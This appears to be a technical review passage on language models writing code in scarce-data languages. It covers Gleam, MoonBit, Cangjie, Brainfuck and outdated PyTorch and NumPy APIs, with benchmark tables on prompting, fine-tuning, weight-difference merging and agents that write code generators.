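A fourth model, Qwen 3, scored 59% to 89% in the high-resource languages, 27% to 84% in the low-resource ones, and 0% to 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. Among the established languages, the number of repositories predicts scores only roughly at best. OpenAI's o3-mini did better in Haskell than in Lua, which has over three times as many repositories. Between Racket and Gleam, however, scores drop sharply. The models had seen even less Gleam than the table suggests, because only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit ones existed before March 2024, the latest training cutoff the developers had disclosed.

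Models scored up to 20% on the easier benchmarks, mostly by solving problems that need no knowledge of the language. One problem gives the first line of a MoonBit function that should return the volume of a cube. The answer, `return l * l * l`, is the same in Java and Rust.

Syntax errors made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit and up to 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam, compared with less than 10% in most of the established languages. Reasoning before answering gave o3-mini no advantage here. It helps a model find an algorithm, but a model cannot work out by reasoning how a new language writes a loop, or that Gleam has no loops.

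Current models have training cutoffs in 2026, so their developers could have trained them on two more years of Gleam and MoonBit code than these older models had. The scores are therefore better evidence of how models handle a language they have barely seen, such as a company's private language, than of how well today's assistants write Gleam.

### Examples, manuals and further training

Giagnorio and colleagues first tried adding help to the prompt. In one version, software picked the five solved problems most similar to the task. In the other, a small model planned the solution, searched the official documentation for each step and summarised what it found. Adding solved problems worked slightly better, doing better in 15 of 24 comparisons and reducing syntax errors by 15%, compared with 9% for the documentation. With five solved problems, GPT-4o's Gleam score rose from 7.6% to 15.5% on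 HumanEval, but only from 1.0% to 1.2% on McEval-Hard. MoonBit gained more, with o3-mini reaching 39% on HumanEval and 12% on McEval-Hard when given five solved problems.

Retrieval may fail because it finds the wrong page, so the team also wrote a manual for each language that covered everything the benchmark problems required. Real users could not do this because they don't know in advance which features a task will need. The manuals still did not help much with hard problems.

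Training worked better. The team collected 18,767 Gleam files and 3,609 MoonBit files from GitHub, added the official documentation, and checked for overlap with the benchmarks. This gave them 28.3 million tokens of Gleam and 13.7 million of MoonBit. For fine-tuning, they could use only functions with a written description, which left 3.6 million tokens of Gleam and 0.5 million of MoonBit. For further pretraining, in which a base model keeps predicting the next token, they could use everything. The table shows how each method changed the pass@1 score, in percent, of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder.

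| Method | Gleam, HumanEval | Gleam, McEval-Hard | MoonBit, HumanEval | MoonBit, McEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, no help | 6.5 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| Instruct model with the manual | 15.6 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 6.6 |
| Instruct model, fine-tuned | 24.7 | 3.0 | 34.7 | 10.9 |
| Base model, further pretraining | 33.0 | 12.5 | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| The same, plus the weight difference | 56.2 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 32.6 |

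Further pretraining on existing code had hardly helped StarCoderBase with OCaml, but it helped here, probably because this code was new to the model. The MoonBit material was only about 1/67,000 the size of the data that trained the largest StarCoder2, yet the last method raised Qwen's MoonBit score to 32.6%, about the same as its Racket score. So little material was presumably enough because Qwen had already learned from other languages how to solve the problems.

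Performance improved more on MoonBit than on Gleam at most stages, although MoonBit had half as much training material. Giagnorio and colleagues note that MoonBit's designers wanted it to be easy for AI models to use. Its function headers also resemble those of Rust, which has about a million repositories, so transfer from Rust may explain the difference equally well.

### Adding the difference between two models

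The method in the last row of the table solves a practical problem. Further pretraining works on a base model, but an assistant has to follow instructions, and earlier research found that further pretraining of an instruct model damages that ability. Repeating the post-training afterwards would be expensive, and model developers rarely publish the data needed to do it.

Giagnorio and colleagues used simple arithmetic instead. It requires three models with the same architecture, which are the original base model, the developer's instruct version of it, and the base model after further pretraining on the new language. If $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of a model, also called its weights, then

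$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Gleam}} + \Delta.$$

Suppose that a single parameter is 0.500 in the base model, 0.530 in the instruct model and 0.480 after training on Gleam. The difference $\Delta$ between the instruct and base values is 0.030, and adding it to 0.480 gives the new value, 0.510. The software repeats this calculation for all 32 billion parameters, with no further training, on an ordinary processor.

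*Chat Vector* (2023) had already applied the method to human languages. It further pretrained Llama 2 on text in another language, then added the difference in weights between Llama 2 and its chat version.

It may seem odd that one can add up what two separate courses of training have taught a model. Substituting the first equation into the second shows what the sum contains:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{Gleam}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

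Both changes start from the same base model. Call them *a* and *b*, and let *f* be any output of the model, such as its score for one possible next token. If the changes are small, calculus gives

$$f(\theta_{\text{base}} + a + b) \approx f(\theta_{\text{base}}) + \nabla f \cdot a + \nabla f \cdot b,$$

where $\nabla f$ measures how strongly each parameter affects the output. The new model's output then shifts by about the sum of the two separate shifts. The approximation leaves out terms in which *a* and *b* interact, and these grow as the changes become larger. Giagnorio and colleagues did the further pretraining with LoRA, a cheap method that keeps the original parameters and learns a compact correction to them, which may have helped to keep the interaction small.

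*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) offers some evidence for this. In controlled experiments, adding such differences worked best when the source and target models were linearly connected, which means roughly that no model on the straight line between their parameters performs badly.

The method avoids the damage to instruct models by learning the change on the base model and then adding it to the instruct model. A base model already predicts raw files, so training it on Gleam files mostly teaches it Gleam. An instruct model would also have to unlearn some of its habits as an assistant. But Giagnorio and colleagues did not train an instruct model on the raw files for comparison, so their results do not show how large that damage would have been.

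Averaged over both languages and two models, the McEval-Hard score was 15.6% after further pretraining and 25.2% after adding the difference. The second model, Qwen 3 8B, outperformed a fine-tuned Qwen 3 four times its size by an average of 12 points over the three benchmarks. The gain from adding the difference probably includes more than instruction following, because developers also use post-training to improve a model's coding, and in Qwen 3 it adds reasoning.

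The method does not always help. The smaller model's score on McEval-Hard in MoonBit went from 19.9% to 19.8%, and its syntax errors in that language rose from 545 to 1,863. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that a merged model with 8 billion parameters scored 3.18% above the official Qwen instruct model on a Cantonese and Hong Kong benchmark, but the merged 30-billion-parameter model scored 2.55% below its official counterpart, mainly because it did worse on questions in English.

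A tool that only completes code as the programmer types does not have to follow instructions, so it does not need the weight difference. Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, built one for Pharo, a descendant of the language Smalltalk with about 2,000 public repositories. Even `if` and `while` are ordinary methods in Pharo, which makes it harder for a model to use what it has learned from other languages. After filtering for licence and for compatibility with recent versions of Pharo, the team had 415 repositories. They continued pretraining existing models on the repositories from before June 2024, then fine-tuned them to fill gaps in real code, and kept the later repositories for testing. The resulting models have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and filled in missing Pharo code better than models more than 60 times their size. The team's largest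 model needs 4.3 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a laptop.

### The errors models make in a new language

Most users will not train a model. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can write Cangjie without further training. Huawei released the language in 2024 for apps on its HarmonyOS operating system. They translated all 164 HumanEval problems and 84 problems from ClassEval, which require a complete class with several methods. Without help, GPT-5 solved 4.8% of these 248 tasks, and Kimi-K2, the best of the six models, solved 15.3%.

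Almost every program that compiled also passed its tests, so the models could solve the problems but could not write the solutions in valid Cangjie. To find out why, the team examined 788 failures by GPT-5 and sorted them into categories, then used two other models to label the rest. The two agreed on about 99% of the labels. Of the failures without help, 84% came from syntax that belongs to another language:

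- `if x > 0:`, the Python form, where Cangjie requires parentheses around the condition
- `for i in range(n)`, Python's way of counting
- `|acc, x|`, Rust's way of starting a small unnamed function

In other failures, models called functions that don't exist in Cangjie. One model that needed part of a string wrote `substring`, which exists in Java and JavaScript. The 2025 study by Giagnorio and colleagues found the same kind of error in Julia, an established language, where models sometimes added an item to a list with `push`, as in many other languages, instead of `push!`. In R the errors were often subtler. One function had to return a list of matching words, but the model's version returned a vector, or a null value when nothing matched.

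Transfer from popular languages can do harm when a model borrows their syntax. Cheng and colleagues tested this by having six models translate the Python solution to each problem into Cangjie. With a short guide to Cangjie's syntax in the prompt, GPT-5 solved 64.0% of the HumanEval problems when given only the description, and 44.5% when also given the Python solution. The share of its programs that compiled fell slightly more, from 67.1% to 45.1%. The Python solution did not hurt every model, and its average effect across all six was small.

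### A syntax guide, retrieval and agents compared

The syntax guide is only 2,146 tokens long and covers 20 topics, such as variables, loops, strings and classes. Cheng and colleagues compared it with retrieval from the official documentation, retrieval from 62,000 functions and classes in public Cangjie code, and coding agents that could read the documentation and run the compiler. The table gives pass@1 in percent over all 248 tasks for code written from a description.

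| Method | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4.8 | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| Syntax guide in the prompt | 50.4 | 40.7 | 33.9 |
| Retrieved code | 33.9 | 23.0 | 16.5 |
| Retrieved documentation | 26.2 | 23.8 | 14.1 |
| Best agent tested with the model | 66.9 | 31.9 | 21.4 |

The guide helped every model more than either kind of retrieval. It also helped GPT-5 much more than the tailored manuals had helped Qwen 2.5 Coder in Gleam. This fits the earlier comparison on R and Racket, in which larger models benefited more from information in the prompt. However, Gleam may also be harder to learn from a short description because it differs more from mainstream languages.

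Retrieval often supplied the wrong material because the search matched words, and a problem description shares few words with the code that solves it. For a problem about the prefixes of a string, it returned documentation about lists, and the model then wrote `substring`, which does not exist. Even with Cangjie code in the prompt, 57% of the remaining failures were foreign syntax, compared with 30% with the guide. The guide reduced foreign-syntax failures from about 80% of all attempts to about 19%. With the guide, most remaining failures were calls to nonexistent functions and type errors, which a page on grammar cannot prevent.

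Only GPT-5 did better as an agent than with the guide. Running in OpenAI's Codex software, it used about 390,000 tokens on each HumanEval problem and 620,000 on each class, roughly 80 times as many as a single attempt with the guide. Qwen3-Coder used about 35,000 tokens per task in one agent program and over 220,000 in another, but solved fewer tasks in either than it did with the guide, which took about 3,300 tokens per task. The agents got the documentation but not the guide, so the study does not show how an agent would do with both.

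Agents did better with Python references because they could run the compiler and replace the Python constructs it rejected. GPT-5 in Codex solved 58.3% of the class problems when given the Python solution and 32.1% without it. This suggests that an agent is a sensible choice for translating existing Python code into a new language.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the agent with repeated attempts. When GPT-5 had the guide and ten attempts per problem, at least one attempt was correct on 96.3% of HumanEval problems (pass@10). One run of the agent solved 84.8% and used about eight times as many tokens. This comparison favours repeated attempts, because a developer without tests would have ten programs and no way to tell which one was right. The tasks also fit in a single file, so the comparison is weak evidence about changes to a large project.

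## Brainfuck and other esoteric languages: scarce data with and without tools

Esoteric languages have little public code because hardly anyone needs them, whereas Gleam and MoonBit, which were designed for practical work, have little because they are new. Programmers invent esoteric languages as puzzles, jokes or art, and the best known, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. In two studies, researchers at Lossfunk gave models the same problems in such languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) found that no model solved more than 11% of the problems in any of the languages when it simply answered a prompt. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), the researchers ran models as agents, and the best one solved 99.7%.

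### Eighty problems in five languages

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems at four levels of difficulty, from printing "Hello World!" and adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Each problem has six tests, and a program must pass all of them. The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, so the problems were not too hard for them.

The table describes the five esoteric languages. The third column shows the number of GitHub repositories that owners have tagged with the language's name, and the last column shows the highest score any model reached without an agent's tools.

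| Language | How its programs work | Tagged repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change numbers in a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have a meaning | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a grid, and the program can run across it in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | There are no variables, only functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
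| Shakespeare | The program is a play, and the dialogue changes the characters' values | 11 | 2.5% |

Python has 684,596 tagged repositories, about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. Tags are optional, so these ratios are rough. Sharma and colleagues counted files in an open code corpus and found that Python had about 100,000 times as many as Brainfuck and 10 million times as many as Shakespeare.

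The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included documentation covering the language's full set of commands, short examples and common mistakes. No model solved any problem above the easiest level. Adding three solved problems to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Sharma and Chopra also let the models revise their programs up to five times. After each attempt, the model received every test's input, expected output and actual output, along with any error message. The best result was nine of 80 problems solved, in Befunge-98. Adding a second model to criticise the code did not help.

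Their appendix casts some doubt on the test of worked examples. The three Brainfuck examples were solutions to problems from the benchmark, so copying them would have scored 3.8%, but GPT-5.4 scored 2.5%. The Whitespace examples also came from the benchmark, and every model scored zero. Either the models could not copy a program from the prompt, or the comparison did not run as described.

Worked examples helped more in an earlier study of languages that resemble Python. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) reports that adding checked solutions to the prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 31% in Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy. Unlike Whitespace, both languages derive from Python, and Sharma and Chopra point out that a model can therefore combine the examples with what it has learned about Python.

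The model names in EsoLang-Bench are also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper lists the same scores under GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 that the current version lists under GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, respectively. Three pairs of different models are very unlikely to match on all 75 scores, so one version almost certainly has the wrong names. The results reported for GPT-5.4 without tools may be those of GPT-5.2.

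### The same problems with a workspace

For the agent study, Sharma and colleagues kept the 80 problems but dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a given language in one long session, and could save files to use on later problems. It had a reference card for the language and could run its programs any number of times on its own inputs. It could submit up to three programs per problem. After each submission it saw how many of the six tests had passed, but not their inputs or expected answers.

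The table shows the percentage of problems solved. GPT-5.4 ran at a very high reasoning setting and GPT-5.4 mini at a medium one.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
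| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

These differences are much larger than those on a familiar language. All six models score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports and requests from Python projects. Kimi K2.5 trails GPT-5.4 by 88 points here, but by only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Neither chance nor the agent software explains the gaps. The team ran every combination three times, and the three results never differed by more than two problems. Kimi ran in the agent program OpenCode and the others in their makers' own software, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved only one or two fewer problems per language when the team moved them to OpenCode.

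Newer flagship models have almost no room to improve on GPT-5.4's results as an agent in these four languages. Sharma and Chopra planned to first update the benchmark on 1 November 2026, adding at least 40 problems that they would keep private. The current 80 problems and their tests are public.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The two strongest agents rarely wrote long Brainfuck programs themselves. Although nothing in the prompt suggested it, they wrote Python programs that output Brainfuck code, a technique Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

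A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, and `+` and `-` change the current cell by one. Square brackets repeat the code between them until the current cell is zero. A comma reads one character and a full stop prints one. To add the number in cell 0 to the number in cell 3, a programmer writes:

```
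[->>>+<<<]
```

This subtracts one from cell 0, moves three cells to the right, adds one, moves back, and repeats until cell 0 reaches zero. The idea is simple, but the programmer must always keep track of the current cell. One extra arrow makes everything after it act on the wrong cells.

A few lines of Python can do the counting:

```python
position = 0

def go(cell):
    global position
    arrows = ">" * (cell - position) or "<" * (position - cell)
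    position = cell
    return arrows

def add(source, target):
    return go(source) + "[-" + go(target) + "+" + go(source) + "]"
```

Here `add(0, 3)` produces the line of Brainfuck above. Calling `add(5, 1)` next produces `>>>>>[-<<<<+>>>>]`, with the right number of arrows from the current position. The programmer can now think about adding one cell to another, and build larger functions from `add` without working out the arrows again.

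Even one of the easiest tasks in the benchmark, reading two whole numbers and printing their sum, takes several steps in Brainfuck. The program reads the numbers one character at a time and receives the character "5" as its code, 53. The sum of 100 and 200 does not fit in one cell, and the numbers may be negative. A correct program therefore has to store each number as a row of digits with a sign, carry from one digit to the next, and turn the result back into characters.

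Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten 1,884-byte program for this problem, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python script to generate Brainfuck, with functions for choosing cells, copying values and doing decimal arithmetic. The script produced a 24,500-byte program that passed all six tests. Opus kept the script in its folder and used it for later problems, so each one needed less work.

For Whitespace, Opus wrote an 84-line generator before trying the first problem. The generator turned named commands such as "push" and "add" into the right spaces, tabs and line breaks. This removed an obstacle that had stopped every model in EsoLang-Bench. Those models often added English sentences or formatting marks to their programs, even when the prompt told them to write only the three invisible characters.

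The results for GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck show how much depends on the set-up.

| Set-up | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One response, with documentation in the prompt | 2 of 80 | 2.5% |
| Up to five revisions after feedback from the interpreter | 5 of 80 | 6.2% |
| Agent that had to write Brainfuck directly | 29 of 80 | 36% |
| Agent that could write generators | 79 of 80 | 98.8% |

The first two rows come from EsoLang-Bench and the last two from the agent study, so the rise from 5 to 29 has several possible causes. The agents could test far more often, keep notes between problems and work for much longer, though they did not receive the expected answers. The model may also have been different, given the confusion over names.

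The rise from 29 to 79 is better evidence because both rows come from the same model and the same tests. Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap, solving 27 problems when it wrote Brainfuck directly and 64 with generators. But to enforce the ban on generators, the team also removed the agents' command line, which is useful for other things, such as running many tests at once, so some of the gap may come from that.

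### Other host languages, advice and helper code

The method seems to work with generators written in any general-purpose language that the model knows well, although Opus 4.6 was somewhat weaker with Rust. When Sharma and colleagues required a particular language, GPT-5.4 solved 79 Brainfuck problems with Python, 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, while Opus solved 64, 63 and 55.

The team then tried to pass the method on to three weaker agents. One version of the prompt contained detailed advice based on Opus's successful session, which was to write a generator, store numbers as decimal digits, test edge cases, and fix the generator instead of its output. The other version added a small library of working code to this advice, without solutions to any of the problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

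| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98, no help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made little difference, while the library raised Sonnet's Brainfuck score to Opus's level. Sharma and colleagues conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could follow the idea but not build the necessary tools. Haiku could not solve many problems even with the tools in its folder.

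The Brainfuck library fits this explanation well because it contained functions for managing cells and doing decimal arithmetic. The Befunge-98 library contained only a simulator, a program that runs Befunge code, and the agents already had an interpreter. Yet with the library, GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 15 problems to solving 64. The agents could edit the simulator, for example to print every step of a run, which may have made errors easier to find.

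More testing helped only some of the agents. The team limited the number of interpreter runs per problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30, and compared the results with those from unlimited runs. Opus 4.6 improved with more runs in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98. Haiku 4.5 stayed close to its lowest score at every limit.

Opus's lead over Sonnet does not come from writing longer answers. On the first 20 Brainfuck problems, Opus solved more than Sonnet with fewer tokens. In Befunge-98, it solved all 20 with about half of Sonnet's tokens.

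### Scarce data or difficult languages

Sharma and Chopra chose esoteric languages because models can have seen little of them in training. But they acknowledge that these languages are also difficult by design. A sum that takes one line in Python took 24,500 bytes in Brainfuck. Even someone who had read every published Brainfuck program would find the language laborious to write, so a low score could come from scarce data, the language's difficulty or both.

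In their appendix, they argue that hard problems alone do not push scores into single digits across a whole benchmark. They point out that AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and found new algorithms, and that models still write good code in Rust, which has much less public code than Python. They concede that they cannot prove that scarce training data caused the low scores.

Most of this reply does not address the stronger form of the objection, which is that the languages are hard to write in. Everyone agrees that the problems are easy, since the best models solve all of them in Python. Success in mathematics has little bearing on how hard a language is to write in. Rust is a better comparison, but it differs from Brainfuck in difficulty as well as in the amount of code available.

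A language's difficulty seems to affect the agents' scores a great deal. Brainfuck has about 16 times as many tagged repositories as Whitespace, but every agent did better in Whitespace except GPT-5.4, which was close to the maximum in both. Sonnet 4.6 solved all the Whitespace problems but only 15% of the Brainfuck ones. Among these languages, the amount of public code is therefore a poor guide to an agent's score. Unlike Brainfuck, Whitespace has commands for arithmetic and for reading and printing whole numbers, so once a generator produces the invisible characters, the rest is fairly ordinary programming.

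Gleam and MoonBit are better evidence that scarcity alone can produce very low scores, because they are ordinary languages and older models could hardly write them. A clean test would need a new language of known difficulty and several models trained on different amounts of it. Sharma and Chopra propose such an experiment, and the agent study also recommends testing agents on a newly invented language.

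### Memorised code and working tools

On its website, *EsoLang-Bench* concludes from the low scores that current code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". The abstract of its workshop version also claims that worked examples mainly activate what a model learned in training.

The agent study contradicts the broader claim. In the earlier version of their paper, Sharma and Chopra reported that coding agents failed at Brainfuck problems involving decimal numbers. They blamed the lack of suitable code in the training data and wrote that "no amount of iteration or retrieval can synthesize it from first principles". Within a few months, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had written their own decimal arithmetic for Brainfuck and used it to solve dozens of problems. These models were newer and worked under more generous rules, and both differences may have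 contributed to the reversal.

Training data still matters to the method. The agents planned in Python, which they knew well from training, and needed to know only a few rules of Brainfuck. This is similar to the transfer between languages in the training experiments, except that the agent also has a program that applies the rules without mistakes. The models may also have seen Brainfuck generators in training, which Sharma and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

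The claim about worked examples is harder to judge because of the doubts about that test and the gains in Pyth and Minipy. The library was also a kind of example, because the agents could read its code as well as run it.

### Generators for an ordinary new language

Sharma and colleagues see esoteric languages as stand-ins for the private languages and configuration formats that companies use internally. Having the model write a Python program that generates the code would probably suit only some of these. Brainfuck has just eight commands, and the hard part is keeping track of memory cells, which a Python program does without error. In a language like Gleam, the hard part is knowing the syntax and library functions. A Python program that generates Gleam has to contain correct pieces of Gleam, so the model must learn those first.

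Generated code is also difficult to maintain, which matters for ordinary software that a team has to read and change, though not for a Brainfuck program that adds two numbers. The team could keep the generator and edit that instead, which is reasonable for a long configuration file. For an application, they would have to write everything in Python and translate it, and would lose much of the benefit of choosing a new language for its features.

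Other parts of the agents' approach should carry over more easily, especially running code early and keeping working pieces for later tasks. The Cangjie experiments support this, although there too only the strongest agent benefited. A company with a private language might therefore help an agent more by giving it tested helper code and a fast way to run programs than by writing longer instructions, at least if the model is strong. The library experiment suggests this, but it covered only short, self-contained problems, and private languages usually come with their own large codebases and libraries.

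## PyTorch, NumPy and Rust: how old code in the corpus affects new code

Python has far more public code than Gleam or Brainfuck, but much of it is out of date. Python programs depend on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Library maintainers keep changing the API, the functions and parameters that programs use to call the library. A corpus mixes code from many years, and files rarely include the version numbers of the libraries they need.

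### Nine thousand old calls and one thousand new ones

PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, has two functions that measure the length of a vector. The older one, `torch.norm`, is deprecated, which means that the maintainers advise against using it and may remove it. Its replacement is `torch.linalg.norm`. Suppose that a corpus contains 9,000 uses of the old call and 1,000 of the new one, in otherwise similar code. If the model gives the old call a probability of *p*, its average loss at that point is

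$$-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at *p* = 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model toward writing the old call nine times in ten, and a model that always picks the most probable token writes it every time. This happens whichever version of PyTorch the user has, because programmers usually record the version in a separate file.

The old call's majority shrinks slowly. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that developers eventually replace only 22% of the deprecated calls in their code. If they replaced 22% of the 9,000 old calls here, the corpus would contain 7,020 old calls and 2,980 new ones, so about 70% would still be old.

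In real code, there are usually more than two ways to do the same thing. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows five completions of the same PyTorch program. One uses `torch.norm`, one uses `torch.linalg.norm`, and the other three check the distance in a different way. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 37.4% of the API calls GPT-3.5 generated were deprecated.

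A model can write outdated code because the new call appeared after its knowledge cutoff, or because the new call is in the corpus but the old one is more common there. Training on more recent data fixes the first problem immediately, but the second goes away only after programmers have written enough code that uses the new call.

When a feature was released shortly before a model's training cutoff, it is hard to tell whether the model fails to use it because of the older code in the corpus or because the corpus has few examples of the feature. *RustEvo²* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that called for `first_chunk_mut`, a method added to Rust in March 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff of April 2024, wrote an older version that bypassed Rust's safety checks, but used the new method correctly when told about it. Liang and colleagues present this as a case of the model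 favouring older patterns, but the corpus could have contained only about a month of code that used the method.

### Three libraries in 29 versions

Many projects stay on old versions of a library for years, so the newest call is not always the right one. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested in *LibEvoBench* whether models know what each version of a library contains. They studied 29 versions in total of PyTorch, NumPy (for arrays of numbers) and SciPy (for scientific calculations). They chose the versions that developers use most, based on about 70,000 files in which Python projects list the libraries they need.

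For each version, the team counted an API as present only if it appeared in both the official documentation and the installed package. An API is stable if its signature (its parameters and their default values) is the same in every version studied, and evolving if the maintainers added, changed or removed it between those versions. The share of evolving APIs ranged from 33% to 71% across the libraries.

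| Task | What the model receives | What it must supply | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calling | Real code from GitHub with one call missing | The call | 29,667 |
| API identification | A description of a function, without its name | The name | 39,665 |
| Signature recall | A function's name and the library version | All its parameters | 55,094 |

The code for the first task comes from projects that specify an exact library version, so the team knew which API was correct. In the first three tests, the model received the code alone, then the code with a description of the missing function, then both with the version number. In the fourth, it received the function's name and the version and had to fill in the parameters.

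### Right for another version

Cipollone and colleagues sort wrong answers into three classes. Suppose a project uses NumPy 1.26 and the missing call is `np.unique`, which removes duplicates from a list:

- `np.sort` is *invalid*, because it exists in that version but is the wrong function.
- `np.unique_values` is *anachronistic*, because NumPy only added it in version 2.0.
- `np.unique_items` is *unknown*, because no version has ever had it.

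Parameters can also be anachronistic or unknown. The team checks each answer against its table of versions, so no person or model has to judge it.

Their summary score, the Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS), combines the results on stable APIs, *S*, and evolving APIs, *E*. For each library and task it is

$$\frac{2SE}{S+E} - 0.5\,\sigma_E - 0.5\,A,$$

with the first term averaged over the versions. That term is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of two numbers. For scores of 95 and 45 it is 61, while the ordinary average is 70. The second term penalises a model whose score on evolving APIs varies between versions, with $\sigma_E$ as the standard deviation. The third penalises anachronistic answers, with *A* as their rate.

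GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on stable APIs and 86.4 on evolving ones, for a harmonic mean of 89.1. Subtracting penalties of 2.0 and 1.0 leaves 86.1. The published score is 86.0 because the team calculated scores separately for each library and task, then averaged them.

### Newer versions, lower scores

The table gives the results for eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs | Gap | SEUS |
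|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 52.6 |

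Scores on stable APIs hardly changed from the oldest version to the newest, while scores on evolving APIs fell. In PyTorch, the gap between the two grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest for GPT-5.1, and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Sonnet 4.6. The larger Qwen models scored higher on every version, but all three declined by about the same amount toward the recent ones. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores, but the gap still grew at nearly the same rate.

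For the strongest models, most of the gap between stable and evolving APIs comes from recalling signatures. In SciPy, GPT-5.5 scored 99.0 on the signatures of stable APIs and 80.1 on evolving ones. When it filled in missing PyTorch calls from a description of the function, it scored 90.4 on stable APIs and 89.0 on evolving ones, a difference within the margin of error. Programmers rarely need every parameter of a function, so the summary score probably overstates how often these models get ordinary calls wrong.

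Answers from the wrong version were also rarer than the theory might suggest. When commercial models filled in calls to evolving APIs, no more than 1.2% of their answers named a function from the wrong version. Far more often, they named a function that exists in the right version but isn't the one the original programmer chose. The benchmark counts only the programmer's choice as correct, so some of these answers may be good code. Models confused versions more often when recalling signatures, where about 4% to 14% of the parameters they gave for changed signatures belonged to another version.

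Adding the version number to the prompt made little difference. In PyTorch, it changed three models' scores on evolving APIs by −0.1 to 1.6 points, and by 1.7 to 2.8 points when they could reason first. Adding a description of the missing function raised scores by 10 to 20 points. The description left out the function's name, its parameters and any mention of versions, so the models mainly learned what the programmer wanted to do rather than how a new API works, although Cipollone and colleagues describe the gain as the benefit of documentation.

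### Does the knowledge cutoff explain the decline?

The recent versions are also closest to each model's cutoff, so the decline could reflect missing training data. Cipollone and colleagues checked this by grouping library releases by how long before or after a model's cutoff they appeared. For models with a cutoff in the middle of the period, scores on evolving APIs fell by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, so the cutoff does matter.

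However, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have training cutoffs later than every version in the benchmark, and their scores on evolving APIs were still lower for newer releases. This is good evidence that new APIs remain harder even when the models could have trained on them.

The team also argues, less convincingly, that if the cutoff caused the decline, scores on stable APIs would fall too. But a stable API is the same in every version, so a model that learned it from old code can use it correctly without recent data.

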